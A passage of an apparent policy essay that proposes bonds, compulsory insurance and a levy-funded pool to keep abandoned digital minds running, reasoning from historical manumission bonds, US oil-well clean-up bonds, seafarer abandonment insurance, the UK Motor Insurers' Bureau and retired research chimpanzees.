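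New York's towns did have a real problem, since owners could abandon slaves by freeing them. A developer might similarly declare its obsolete minds free and stop paying for them. If the endowment already exists and stays with the mind, the developer neither pays more nor saves money by freeing it.

Under a New York act of 1799, children born to slave women were legally free but owed their mother's owner service into their twenties. *1799. gradual abolition* (2020) shows that an owner could give notice and abandon such a child after supporting it for its first year, and the state would then pay up to $3.50 a month. Owners who gave no notice remained liable for the child's support until its service would have ended. A similar rule would give creators a reason to report unwanted minds instead of quietly erasing them, but it would also let the creator in the example pay $2 million for one year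 and leave the public to pay the rest.

### Whom the bond protected

The father's bond protected the parish from the child's costs but gave the child no money directly. A parish that had taken a lump sum had a reason to spend as little of it as possible. New York's bond after 1717 worked the same way. If Cambridge had gone hungry without applying for relief, his guarantors would have owed nothing.

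The original New York act had at least made the annuity payable to the freed person, as did Jamaica's law. A Jamaican owner had to give the churchwardens security for £5 a year for the freed person's life, according to *An act for regulating the manumission of negro, mulatto, and other slaves*, from Laws of Enslavement and Freedom in the Anglo-Atlantic World. The legislators' stated concerns were nuisance and theft, not the welfare of freed people, but a freed person could expect the £5 without first becoming destitute. This kind of security costs more because it pays out for every freed person, not only those who end up on relief.

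A digital mind's survival could depend on whether the bond pays for its upkeep or only reimburses the government. An erased mind costs nothing to run and will never apply for public support. If the bond only reimbursed the government, the creator could avoid paying by erasing the mind, and officials who wanted to avoid the expense would have little reason to object. The bond would have to pay whoever ran the mind to keep it running at a speed fixed in advance, and the creator should forfeit the bond if they erased the mind to save money.

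## Clean-up bonds for oil and gas wells

When an oil or gas well stops making money, somebody still has to pay to plug it, remove the equipment and restore the land, or the well may leak methane and pollute groundwater. The company that drilled it may be bankrupt by then, so US regulators require a bond before drilling starts. For decades the bonds they required were far too small, and taxpayers are now paying to clean up wells that operators abandoned.

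### Why firms with little to lose take too many risks

The threat of a lawsuit should make people careful, but it works poorly on anyone who couldn't pay the damages. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) modelled how people behave when their assets are worth less than the harm they might cause. Suppose someone spends x on care, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. An accident would do harm h, and the person owns assets y. Since nobody can pay more than they own, the person chooses x to minimise

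x + p(x)·min(y, h),

while the full cost to everyone is x + p(x)·h. If y is smaller than h, the person ignores part of the harm. They spend too little on care, and may take up the activity even when the harm it can be expected to do outweighs what they gain.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the person expects to pay only $1,000. A precaution that cut the risk from 1% to 0.9% would prevent $1,000 of expected harm but save the person only $100, so they wouldn't take it if it cost $200.

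Regulators can respond by admitting only people with enough assets, or by making everyone buy insurance. Another of Shavell's examples shows what each rule costs. If his units are read as thousands of dollars, an activity has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, however careful people are, so the expected harm is $10,000. A third of people would gain $15,000 from it and should take part. The rest would gain only $5,000 and shouldn't, but those with less than $50,000 in assets will do it anyway, because they expect to lose less than $5,000.

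If the regulator requires $50,000 in assets, these people stay out, but so does someone with $30,000 who would have gained $15,000 and ought to take part. Compulsory insurance works better because everyone then expects to pay $10,000, through premiums or from their own assets, which deters anyone who would gain only $5,000. The person with $30,000 can afford to take part, and the rule excludes only those with less than $10,000.

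When care affects the risk, insurers can charge careless customers more only if they can see how careful each customer is. Otherwise, insurance gives customers less reason to be careful, and a minimum asset requirement may work better. Shavell also thinks companies are less likely than individuals to be shut out unfairly, because they may be able to borrow against future profits to pay the premium.

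### How well bonds work

The Bureau of Land Management, which leases federal land to drillers, must obtain an adequate bond before an operator disturbs the ground. *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026), a fact sheet from the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, describes how these bonds work. An operator can post a bond for the wells on one lease or a blanket bond for all its wells in a state. It can pledge cash or something close to cash, such as a Treasury security, or pay a surety company to guarantee the sum. The Bureau returns the bond once the operator has cleaned up. If the operator doesn't clean up, the Bureau spends the money on the work and taxpayers cover any shortfall.

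The Bureau set the minimum bond amounts in 1951 and 1960 and did not change them until 2024, when it raised them. In 2026 it proposed lowering them.

| Wells covered | Minimum before 2024 | Minimum under the 2024 rule | Proposed in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lease | $10,000 | $150,000 | $10,000 |
| One operator's wells in a state | $25,000 | $500,000 | $25,000 |
| One operator's wells nationwide | $150,000 | Abolished | Bureau asked for views |

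Inflation reduced the real value of the old minimum bonds. The $10,000 minimum from 1960 would be about $109,000 in 2025 dollars, and wells have also become deeper and more expensive to plug.

Blanket bonds made matters worse because their minimums were the same however many wells they covered. An operator with 100 wells in a state could post the same $25,000 as an operator with ten. Taxpayers for Common Sense quotes Bureau figures showing that the average nationwide bond covered 295 wells and came to $671 per well. The Bureau puts the average cost of cleaning up a well at $71,000.

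### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Oil and Gas* (2019) that the Bureau held an average of $2,122 in bonds per well in 2018, slightly less than the $2,207 it had held ten years earlier. GAO estimated that cleaning up a well usually cost between $20,000 and $145,000.

Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Oil and Gas Bonding Fact Sheet* (2021) reports that 84% of the bonds, covering 99.5% of the wells, were too small to pay for clean-up even at $20,000 a well.

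The Bureau was supposed to review each bond every five years and had the power to raise it. But 82% of bonds were at the minimum, and GAO found that the reviews mostly hadn't led to higher bonds, according to Nelson's *GAO report on BLM bonding urges changes*. Between July 2017 and April 2019, GAO reported, the Bureau identified 89 more wells that it would have to clean up because the operators' bonds were too small.

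The public is now paying for far more than those 89 wells. A federal infrastructure law set aside $4.7 billion for orphaned wells, whose operators have disappeared or can't pay. About $400 million of that was for federal and tribal land. At the Bureau's average cost, it would clean up about 5,600 wells, but there were at least 15,913 known orphaned wells on that land at the end of 2021.

States are paying too. Utah has spent $5.8 million plugging 154 wells, according to KUNC's *Proposed rule change at BLM would make it easier, cheaper to lease* (2026). KANW's *New Mexico State Land Office finalizes increased bonding requirements* (2026) reports that a legislative committee in New Mexico estimated that 1,400 wells could cost the state $700 million to $1.6 billion.

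### The federal increase and the plan to reverse it

The higher minimums applied to new leases from June 2024, and operators with existing leases got two or three years to comply. In December 2025 the Bureau issued a rule giving these operators another year, until June 2027, to increase their statewide bonds (*Extension of phase-in deadline for federal onshore oil and gas statewide bonds*). Six months later it proposed to restore the old minimums for lease and statewide bonds, and took comments until 24 August 2026.

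The Bureau of Land Management's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), which sets out the proposal, argues that large bonds tie up capital and so reduce drilling. The Bureau thinks the old minimums are enough because it can raise individual bonds when it reviews them. Since GAO's report, it has changed these reviews to score operators by risk and set deadlines, and it now requires any operator with more than half its wells idle to post a bond for the full cost of clean-up.

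That is an improvement, but it requires the most money from operators whose wells have largely stopped earning income and who are therefore the least able to pay.

If the old rules returned and average cover fell back to its 2023 level, the Bureau would hold about $356 million in bonds toward the $6.5 billion cost of cleaning up the wells now producing. Taxpayers for Common Sense calls the difference, about $6.2 billion, the public's exposure. The public would pay that much only in the worst case, in which no operator cleaned up any wells and the Bureau never raised a bond.

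The $500,000 minimum still ignores how many wells an operator has. The watchdog estimates that cleaning up the wells under the median statewide bond would cost $497,000, which is almost exactly the minimum. But the mean cost is $4.7 million, because some operators have far more wells than others. The minimum can therefore be enough for a typical operator and still leave most of the total cost uncovered.

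New Mexico has tried both blanket minimum bonds and per-well bonds. In September 2026 its State Land Office raised the minimum bond to $150,000 for companies leasing state land. Until then a company could cover potentially hundreds of wells with $10,000 to $25,000, though plugging just one tends to cost at least $100,000. *New Mexico commission approves updated oil and gas cleanup rules* (Bowling, 2026) reports that another state body had voted in July to require $150,000 per well from any operator with more than 20% of its wells inactive. Unlike a blanket minimum, a per-well bond grows with the operator's liabilities.

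### What happened when Texas required bonds from everyone

A 2001 Texas law required drillers to buy private cover for damage beyond what their own assets could pay for. From March 2002, the state began applying the requirement to each firm when its annual licence came up for renewal. Firms couldn't change their renewal dates, according to the online appendix to Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, so two similar drillers could come under the rule months apart because one renewed in spring and the other in winter. This lets a researcher separate the effect of the bond requirement from changes that hit all firms at once, such as a fall in the oil price.

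In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) found that small firms' environmental outcomes improved substantially and their production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and he thinks it may have cost society more than it was worth. Much of this fits Shavell's prediction. Firms that could escape their debts through bankruptcy had been drilling too much and taking too little care, and they drilled less and took more care once they had to pay for cover in advance.

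The Texas result is better evidence than the history of New York's manumission bonds, because opinion about slavery in New York was changing at the same time as the law. It is also encouraging for an endowment duty, because most of the oil was still produced, by firms with better records. But large Texas drillers were cleaner than small ones, and nobody knows whether large AI companies would treat digital minds better than small companies or individuals would. The result therefore supports requiring cover from everyone more than it supports favouring big creators.

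### Old wells and weak buyers

A company can also avoid the clean-up bill by selling a well before it runs dry. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that US wells change hands often, especially those that bring in little revenue, which tend to go to firms with lower revenue. Their data came from California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026).

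NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* summarises two possible reasons for such sales. A small firm with low overheads may be able to keep an old well profitable for longer, or a rich firm may want to hand the well to a poor one that will go bankrupt instead of plugging it. Armitage and colleagues found that wells produced about as much after a sale as similar wells that were not sold, but were less likely to end up plugged. The lower plugging rate alone could mean that the new owners were still using the wells. But if buyers were simply better at running old wells, one might expect more oil from them, so the two findings together suggest that at least some sellers were avoiding the cost of plugging.

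Obsolete digital minds would be obvious candidates for this kind of sale. A developer with 1,000 minds that earned less than they cost to run could sell them for a dollar to a company with no other business. That company would run them until its money ran out and then close.

New Mexico now stops operators with unstable finances from buying ageing wells, and a regulator could similarly bar financially weak companies from acquiring minds. A simpler rule would keep the seller's bond in force until the buyer posted its own full cover. The developer would then save nothing by selling to a weak company, but useful sales could still go ahead. For example, a host with cheap electricity might be able to run one of the minds for $1,500 a year instead of $2,000. If its costs also fell by 10% a year, it would need only $12,500 of cover where the developer needed $16,700, so both companies could gain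 from the sale at no loss to the mind.

### A bond for every copy

A regulator that copied the old well rules might let each creator cover all their minds with a blanket bond of, say, $50,000. That would endow three minds if running costs fell by 10% a year, but would provide only half of what one mind would need if costs stayed constant. A creator of 1,000 minds would have posted $50 for each, enough to run them all for about nine days.

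Copying makes this fault far more serious for digital minds than for wells. A driller needs a rig and a permit for each new well, so a regulator at least knows the number is rising. A creator could go from one mind to 1,000 in an afternoon, so a review every five years would come much too late. The cover has to rise before each new copy starts running.

Whoever holds the money could issue a numbered certificate for each $16,700 of cover. Hosting companies could then refuse to start a mind without an unused certificate, so starting 1,000 copies would take 1,000 certificates and $16.7 million of cover. This wouldn't stop a creator who owned the hardware, but a few large hosts are easier to supervise than everyone who rents from them.

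The sum for each mind should also change with the price of computing. Regulators could write the formula c/(r+g) into the rule and update it each year with current rents and maintenance wages, instead of fixing a dollar figure as the Bureau did in 1951. Creators would get some of their security back when costs fell as expected, but they would owe more when rents jumped, perhaps at a time when every creator was short of money. The opening sum should therefore include a margin for at least one bad year.

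The two kinds of bond should also have different conditions for release. A well operator gets its bond back once it has safely plugged the well, an outcome most people welcome. The nearest equivalent for a digital mind is erasure, and a creator who erases a mind to save money should lose the bond.

### Cash, a surety's guarantee and a company's own promise

A cash deposit protects the mind best. If the creator dies, vanishes or goes bankrupt, the money is already there, provided the law keeps it from the creator's other creditors. A well-invested deposit of the full amount is in effect the endowment. Its drawback is that it ties up $16,700 per mind even when the creator pays the running costs out of income. The Bureau has the same complaint about well bonds.

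With a surety bond, the creator would pay the running costs each year, and the surety would hand over the endowment if the payments stopped. If the surety thinks the creator has a 2% chance of defaulting in the coming year and expects to recover nothing from them afterwards, a fair premium on the $16,700 endowment is about $330, before the surety's expenses and profit. The creator would then need roughly $2,330 in the first year for the premium and running costs, instead of $16,700.

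The mind would then depend on the surety as well as on its creator. Oil companies tend to go bankrupt together when prices collapse, and creators might well too, because a better model could make thousands of older minds unprofitable within weeks. A surety that bonded 100,000 minds at a 2% premium would collect about $33 million a year. If a tenth of those minds lost their funding in one year, it would owe $167 million. The regulator would have to check that the surety held enough reserves for such a year, much as supervisors check insurers and banks.

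The guarantee should also require the surety to pay out if it withdraws and no one replaces it. Otherwise the surety could cancel its cover when the creator got into trouble and leave the minds unprotected. The surety should have to pay as soon as the running costs go unpaid, and settle any dispute with the creator later. If it spent three months disputing a claim for 1,000 minds, somebody else would have to cover about half a million dollars of bills.

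A company's own promise to pay costs it nothing in advance, adds almost nothing to the duty it already has, and becomes worthless if the company fails. Accepting such promises from the largest developers would be risky even though they look most able to keep them, because a large developer could also have the most minds, all of which would lose their funding if it collapsed. It would also give large developers a competitive advantage over smaller rivals that had to provide cash.

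### Who could still afford to create a mind

A full bond for one mind would cost $16,700 in cash if costs fell as assumed, or $100,000 if they stayed constant. A large company could easily pay either sum, but most individuals would struggle to pay even the smaller one. Critics could therefore object that bonds would let only the rich create digital minds.

Small oil producers have made much the same complaint about the 2024 increase. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, they told the Bureau that the higher bonds were a serious financial barrier and that the surety market hadn't solved the problem. Troy Shelley, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants small producers to be able to start up, and warns against bonds so high "that you ruin the industry". But he also told Utah Public Radio, in *Lower oil and gas bonds on federal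 land could cost taxpayers billions* (2026), that the public shouldn't pay for these producers' failures, and that $25,000 wouldn't even get someone out to plug a well.

The usual reply is that a surety charges according to risk, so it can accept people who couldn't meet a cash requirement. In Texas, insurers based premiums on each driller's safety record and ability to pay for environmental damage, according to the American Economic Association. A surety for digital minds could likewise charge a creator with a steady job and a 2% chance of default $330 a year, and one with a 10% chance $1,670. The higher premium would give the second creator a reason to become more reliable.

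This reply is weaker for digital minds than for accidents. In Shavell's example, a person with $10,000 can buy $100,000 of protection because the accident happens only one time in ten. A mind's running costs are certain to arise, so the surety's only risk is that the creator won't pay them. If the creator plainly can't, a fair premium is the whole $16,700. The creator in the earlier example, with $60,000 a year, could probably get cover for three minds and pay about $7,000 in the first year for their upkeep and premiums. No sensible surety would cover all 1,000 unless the minds' own earnings looked very safe.

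So a surety helps people who have a good income but few savings, and leaves out those who couldn't support a mind anyway. The rule is mostly meant to exclude the second group. It is unfair to creators who would have kept paying but can't prove it. Such creators might be common at first, because nobody has records of how often creators default, and a surety may not bother to assess someone who wants to start a single mind.

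Shavell found that when the state's only tool is a minimum asset requirement, the best minimum is always below the full harm, because setting it slightly lower lets in some people who ought to take part. But he assumed that care affects the chance of harm and not its size. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, assumed the reverse and found that banning judgment-proof people from the activity could be best. Their version seems closer to this case, because a creator of digital minds has much control over the size of the bill through the number of copies and the hardware each one needs.

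Lowering the bond so that poorer people could create minds would also put the risk on the minds, which would run out of money sooner if their creators failed. Legislators who want more people to be able to create a mind could instead pay part of the premium on each person's first one. That would be cheap at $330 a year, the mind would still have full cover, and the public would know what it was paying for.

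## Compulsory insurance for abandoned seafarers and victims of uninsured drivers

A bond protects a dependant only if someone requires the responsible person to post it. Shipowners have to insure their crews against abandonment, yet nearly half of those who abandoned a crew in 2025 had no valid cover. British motorists must also buy insurance, and a fund financed by insurers compensates people injured by drivers who don't. A similar fund could support digital minds whose creators neither endowed nor insured them.

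### What a shipowner's insurer has to pay

In 2014, governments amended the Maritime Labour Convention, a treaty that sets minimum working conditions at sea, to protect crews whose shipowners had left them on board without pay, supplies or a way home. Cheng (2020) explains in *The effectiveness of the Maritime Labour Convention's financial security certificates* that the amendments took effect on 18 January 2017 and were mainly meant to introduce a certificate guaranteeing the crew's wages and journey home.

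Under the convention, a shipowner abandons a seafarer by not paying for the journey home, by leaving the seafarer without necessary maintenance and support, or by otherwise cutting ties, which includes not paying wages for at least two months. Maintenance and support means food, accommodation, drinking water, medical care and enough fuel to survive on board. Any one of the three failures is enough, so a crew without food can claim straight away.

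The ship must carry a certificate from the insurer and display a copy where the crew can see it. The certificate includes the insurer's name and a contact for help. Seafarers can claim from the insurer directly, so they don't have to find the owner or win a lawsuit first. The insurer must pay promptly, though the convention sets no number of days. The insurer owes up to four months of unpaid wages, up to four months of other contractual entitlements, and the cost of food, medical care and other essentials until the seafarer gets home. It can then seek to recover what it has paid from the owner. An insurer that wants to end the policy early must give the ship's country of registration at least 30 days' notice.

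For wages beyond the four months, the crew can ask a court to arrest the ship and sell it, according to Seafarers' Rights International's *Your rights*.

The direct claim would suit digital minds well because, if a creator stopped paying, the host could bill the insurer named on the certificate and the mind wouldn't need a lawyer. The two-month wait for unpaid wages would be harder to copy. Running the 1,000 minds from the earlier example for two months costs about $330,000, and a host might not lend that much to a customer who had disappeared.

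A crew is also much cheaper to insure than a digital mind. The insurer's duty ends when the seafarers reach home, where they can look for other work. An obsolete mind has no home where someone else will pay its running costs, so four months of cover would only delay its erasure. To prevent that erasure, the insurer would have to provide the whole endowment.

### Abandoned crews and missing cover

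Reports of abandonment have risen sharply since the amendments took effect. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, keeps a database of cases with the International Labour Organization. IMO's *Legal Committee, 111th session (LEG 111), 22-26 April 2024* (2024) lists 12 to 19 reports a year from 2011 to 2016 and 142 in 2023. Nautilus Federation's *IMO Legal Committee to tackle criminalisation* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at 409, affecting 6,264 seafarers. More than 291 further reports had followed by early December 2026. About 40 of the ships were in the Persian Gulf, where conflict between the United States and Iran was endangering shipping, according to cash.ch's *Dutzende Tote* (2026).

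Better reporting probably explains part of this rise. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), which represents transport unions, filed 98% of the reports for 2025, and crews have more reason to contact it now that an insurer may pay. The insurance itself may also have caused some of the rise, since an owner can abandon a crew more easily if an insurer will fly them home. But that can't explain the 185 of the 409 cases (45%) in which the ship lacked the mandatory cover.

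That share is presumably far higher than among ships in general. If one ship in 20 sailed without cover (an invented figure), an uninsured ship's crew would be about 16 times as likely to be abandoned as an insured ship's. This makes sense because an owner who stops paying wages has probably stopped paying the insurer too.

Such owners also tend to choose lenient regulators. Many register their ships in a country other than their own, under what unions call a flag of convenience. The ITF (2026) estimates that about 30% of the world's merchant ships fly these flags, but they made up 82% of the ships on which owners abandoned crews in 2025. On those figures, abandonment is more than ten times as common under a flag of convenience as under other flags. But the ITF campaigns against these flags and decides which countries count, and the ships may also be older and less profitable than the rest.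 Nobody knew the insurer of 192 of the 410 abandoned ships the ITF counted, which is another sign of evasion.

The Turkish owner of the *Lady Mina* seems to have forged the ship's insurance certificate. In May 2026, when the ship was in Las Palmas, a seafarer on board asked the union for help getting home. He had been on the ship for more than 13 months, although the convention allows only 11, and the chief engineer had not been paid since January. The Spanish authorities detained the ship, and its insurance papers appeared to be fraudulent, according to ITF's *Abandoned and unpaid*. After several days of negotiation the owner paid two of the crew and sent them home, but left six others on board. By July it owed those six $68,000, and charity volunteers were bringing them food.

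The same owner had abandoned another crew on the ship in Algeria. That case was added to the public database in December 2024, yet the ship was still in service 17 months later. The ITF eventually helped the remaining seafarers get home, but La Provincia's *Más de 245 marinos desamparados en el Puerto de Las Palmas* (2026) still listed the case as unresolved in August. The newspaper also describes the *Grona Kestrel*, which reached the same port that year with 15 crew who were owed $147,176. Its owner soon paid them and sent them home, although it owed more than twice as much.

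Even a crew with an insurer can wait a long time for help. Four Indian seafarers on the *Eleen Armonia*, off Nigeria, had gone without pay since June 2025. One of them told the ITF that the insurer offered to help in December, but then said it was waiting for the shipping company's permission. A right to claim directly from the insurer does little good if the insurer lets the owner delay the claim. An insurer of digital minds should have to pay within days, without needing the creator's consent.

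When nobody else pays for abandoned seafarers, their union often does, but digital minds have no union to do this for them. The union paid for the Indian crew's journey home from the *Mister Yunis*, which was abandoned in Turkey in 2025 and has no insurance dates in the database. According to Abandoned Seafarers' *Mister Yunis abandoned in Tuzla, Türkiye (2025)*, the master wrote that everyone had received full wages, while the ITF said the Indians had gone home without theirs. Across all the 2025 cases, the ITF recovered $16.5 million of the $25.8 million that crews were owed.

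Compulsory insurance would help most when a creator meant to comply but later ran out of money. Minds whose creator never meant to pay would still need another source of support.

### The Motor Insurers' Bureau

Anyone injured by an uninsured driver in the UK can claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB), a non-profit body that all motor insurers fund. Under agreements with the government, it pays the judgments that an insurer would have paid if the driver had bought cover. It also compensates victims of drivers who can't be traced.

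The MIB settled the claims of more than 34,000 people in 2024 and paid them over £400 million, according to its *2024 Annual Report and Accounts*. It recovered £17.8 million from uninsured drivers and its foreign counterparts, less than 4.5% of what it paid out. Insurers cover the difference through a levy, which the Department for Transport's *Motor Insurance* (2026) puts at about £507 million, or about £12 for each of the 42 million policies on the MIB's database.

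Another estimate gives a similar result. Claims involving uninsured drivers made up about 2.2% of the average premium in 2024. The average premium for a private car that year was £622, according to the ABI, the insurers' trade association, so these claims accounted for about £14 of it. The MIB says that fewer uninsured drivers would mean cheaper insurance for the "honest majority", so it evidently expects insurers to pass the levy on.

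Nearly two thirds of new claims to the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB) in 2024 involved hit-and-run drivers. The MIB doesn't need to know who caused an accident before it helps the victim, and a fund for digital minds could support those with anonymous creators in the same way. But the fund would have to work faster than the MIB, which took 271 days to settle a claim at the end of 2024, down from 320 at the start of the year. Running 1,000 minds for 271 days would cost about $1.5 million, so the fund should pay the host first and investigate afterwards.

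The scheme is inexpensive even though it recovers so little, partly because few people drive without insurance. About 300,000 uninsured cars are on UK roads each day, and police seized almost 160,000 in 2025, according to TransportXtra's *Record 160,000 uninsured cars seized in the UK* (2026). The authorities also use the policy database to find drivers who appear to have no insurance. In 2024 they and the MIB sent these drivers 961,844 letters, and 627,053 people then corrected their records or bought cover.

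Most uninsured drivers also don't injure anyone in a given year. The MIB received 8,206 new claims against uninsured drivers in 2024, roughly one for every 37 uninsured cars. Every unendowed mind, by contrast, would need money from the fund.

### The European Parliament's plan for robots

In February 2017 the European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* asked the European Commission to consider making producers or owners of certain robots buy insurance, as car owners must. A fund would pay for damage that no policy covered, and a registration number would link each robot to its fund. The scheme would have compensated people harmed by robots, but it would not have required anyone to pay for a robot's own upkeep.

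The resolution also raised the possibility of making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. This idea attracted most of the criticism, including an open letter from robotics and law experts. In 2020, Parliament itself rejected legal personality for AI but still wanted compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk systems. The Commission's 2022 draft directive would only have made it easier for victims to prove their claims, leaving insurance for a later review. The Commission withdrew the draft in 2025. The EU extended its rules on defective products to software, but did not require insurance or create a fund.

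Much of the 2017 plan could be adapted to digital minds by making the mind the beneficiary. But European governments would not require insurance to protect people injured by robots, so they are unlikely to be more willing to require it to protect the robots themselves.

### A levy for unendowed minds

Suppose there are 1,000 digital minds, each needing an endowment of $16,700, and 50 of them have none. The fund needs $835,000 to endow these 50. It might recover 12% of that from their creators, the same share it would recover by taking all $2 million from the creator who owes $16.7 million. The creators of the other 950 minds would have to pay the remaining $735,000 or so, which is about $770 per mind.

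In general, if E is the endowment, u the share of minds without one, and q the share of the shortfall that the fund recovers, the levy on each endowed mind is

E·(1−q)·u/(1−u).

The last part, u/(1−u), is the number of unendowed minds that each endowed mind has to support. It grows slowly at first as u rises, and then very fast.

| Share of minds unendowed | Levy on each endowed mind | Levy as a share of the mind's own endowment |
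|---|---|---|
| 1% | $150 | 1% |
| 5% | $770 | 5% |
| 6.5% | $1,020 | 6% |
| 20% | $3,700 | 22% |
| 50% | $14,700 | 88% |

The 6.5% row uses the share of Irish vehicles that were uninsured or unregistered at the end of 2025, from the Irish Examiner's *One in 15 vehicles on Irish roads uninsured or unregistered in 2025* (2026). Insurance is compulsory for drivers there, so a rate of 5% isn't especially pessimistic.

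Preventing defaults would save more than recovering money from defaulters. If 5% of minds are unendowed, raising recoveries from 12% to the German rate of 17% would cut the levy by about $44, while reducing the unendowed share to 4% would cut it by about $160.

The levy could also increase the number of defaults. At a 5% default rate, a creator pays about $17,500 for each mind instead of $16,700, which most would probably accept. At 50%, a creator pays $31,400, nearly the cost of endowing two minds. A creator who planned to comply might then move abroad, make fewer minds or give up, and each departure would leave fewer people to share the cost.

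Suppose the creators of 100 of the 950 endowed minds start them in another country instead. The levy on the remaining 850 rises from $770 to about $860. If those creators stay and start the same 100 minds without endowments, the levy rises to about $2,600, because the fund loses 100 contributors and has 100 more minds to support. Other creators may then do the same to avoid the higher levy. If this continued, the fund would have many minds to support and hardly any contributors.

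Motor insurance is less exposed to this problem because one person can drive only one car at a time. A single creator could raise the levy for everyone by making copies. In a country with 19,000 endowed minds, the creator in the example would bring the unendowed share to 5% by starting 1,000 minds without endowments. If the creator started 19,000, the share would be 50%, the creator's $2 million would cover less than 1% of the shortfall, and the levy would be about $16,600.

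A fund that promises to support every mind left unfunded would need some limit on how many minds a creator could start without paying. Bostrom and Shulman think this kind of safety net would soon require limits on AI reproduction.

A cap on the levy would protect compliant creators but leave less money to run the unfunded minds. If 20% of minds had no endowment and the cap was $2,000, the fund would have about $10,000 for each unfunded mind, including recoveries. It could run them at about three-fifths of their intended speed if computing made up nearly all of the cost. Legislators could use taxes to cover the shortfall.

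The fund should collect the full endowment when a mind joins it, rather than only each year's running costs. Collecting only running costs would lower the first year's levy, at 5%, from $770 to about $93, but the fund would then depend on creators continuing to pay. The MIB works somewhat like this. At the end of 2024 it expected to pay almost £3.0 billion on claims but held only £236 million in investments, because its members reimburse its spending. Those members can expect British people to go on buying motor insurance, but nobody could be as confident that creators would go on making digital minds. The fund should also charge the creator separately for the levy, since taking it from another mind's endowment would leave that mind short of money too.

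### How insurers discourage defaults

An insurer usually leaves part of a loss with the customer, such as the first £500 of a driver's claim, to give them a reason to be careful. The limit on wage cover for seafarers also leaves part of the loss uninsured, but the crew bear it if the owner can't pay. The *Lady Mina*'s chief engineer had worked for about six months without pay, so even a genuine policy would have left him about two months' wages short.

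The insurer of a digital mind should collect the creator's share in advance. It could require the creator to deposit 20% of the $16,700 endowment, or $3,340, and insure the remaining $13,360 itself. A creator who defaulted would lose the deposit, but the mind would still have the full $16,700.

Insurers can also charge more to customers with a bad record, or refuse them altogether. The abandonment database lets them do this with shipowners. India has gone further, telling recruitment agencies to stop supplying Indian crews to 86 ships with repeated abandonments. A public register of creators who had defaulted would help insurers avoid the worst risks. However, refusing to insure those creators wouldn't stop them from starting minds unless somebody also checked that they had a policy.

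Each policy should cover a fixed number of minds, and the insurer could ask to see the creator's accounts before agreeing to cover more. It could also check each month whether the minds were earning enough to pay for themselves, and demand a larger deposit while the creator still had money.

Cancellation would be as dangerous here as with a surety bond. The 30 days' notice for ships gives the authorities time to act, but an owner who is already neglecting the crew may not buy another policy. An insurer of minds should be free to stop covering new copies immediately, but not to drop minds already running.

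A pooled fund would have to support minds whose creators no insurer would accept. Many of those creators would be unable to pay a court judgment, so the fund would probably recover less of its money than an ordinary insurer would.

### Port inspectors and data-centre operators

The country that registers a ship is supposed to verify its insurance, and inspectors in the ports it visits can check again. They can detain a ship without proper papers, as the Spanish authorities did with the *Lady Mina*. But this usually happens after the crew has sailed, and a certificate doesn't prove that an insurer will pay.

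In April 2026 the IMO's legal committee worried that some registries could not judge insurers properly. Members wanted certificates to guarantee cover that people could enforce, but were wary of a worldwide list of reputable insurers, which might be impractical and unfair to competitors. They also heard of more than 500 ships flying false flags, according to LISCR (2026), a summary by the company that runs Liberia's ship registry. Some registries had struck ships off while abandonment cases were still open, although this doesn't end the responsibilities they already had.

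Before starting each copy, a data-centre operator could look up the mind's numbered certificate in a central register and confirm within seconds that the cover was real and unused. British police already check motor insurance in much the same way. In 2024 they made more than 45,000 enquiries to the MIB's helpline, and about a third ended with officers seizing the vehicle.

Operators make money by renting out their machines, so they have a conflict of interest that port inspectors don't. The law could make an operator pay the running costs of any mind it starts without a valid certificate until the fund or an insurer takes over. An operator that had to pay $2,000 a year for each uncertified mind would have good reason to check certificates carefully. Regulators could charge an operator the full endowment for a deliberate breach.

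The rule would have to treat running minds differently from those not yet started. Refusing to start a mind without an insurance certificate harms nobody who exists, but switching off a running mind because its certificate has expired could destroy it. A detained ship, by contrast, can still shelter its crew. When a running mind's certificate lapses, the operator should report it, keep the mind running and claim the cost from the insurer or the fund.

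An operator could easily check a number but might not know whether the software needed one, because customers can encrypt their work and a creator could describe a digital mind as an ordinary program. If every sufficiently capable system required a refundable deposit, the operator would not have to decide which ones were digital minds. The operator would still have to measure capability, or rely on the developer's description and risk a penalty if the description was false.

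A creator who owned the hardware could avoid commercial operators. Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to be able to monitor privately owned computers that can run digital minds. They suggest that a digital inspector could examine a machine, report any crime and then discard its memories, so that the owner's legitimate secrets didn't leak. The inspector might itself be a digital mind that needs an endowment. Bostrom and Shulman also acknowledge that cryptography may make some things easier to hide. Many people would object to such searches, at least in their homes. A government might begin with large private data centres, whose purchases of chips and electricity are hard to conceal. Someone running a few minds at home would probably escape notice, and the fund would have to support those minds if their creator later abandoned them.

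## Public money for retired and abandoned research chimpanzees

Unlike an insurers' fund, which needs enough people to keep contributing, a government can tax everyone. The US government pays for the lifelong care of chimpanzees that its researchers no longer need. The law requiring this didn't protect a colony in Liberia that an American blood bank had used for research, and those animals came to depend on charity.

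### A surplus of chimpanzees

In 1986 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, began breeding chimpanzees at five institutions, partly because it expected to need them for AIDS research. The breeding succeeded, but researchers wanted far fewer animals than NIH had expected. By 1997 US biomedical laboratories had about 1,500 chimpanzees, according to the National Research Council's *Chimpanzees in Research* (1997), a report by an expert committee.

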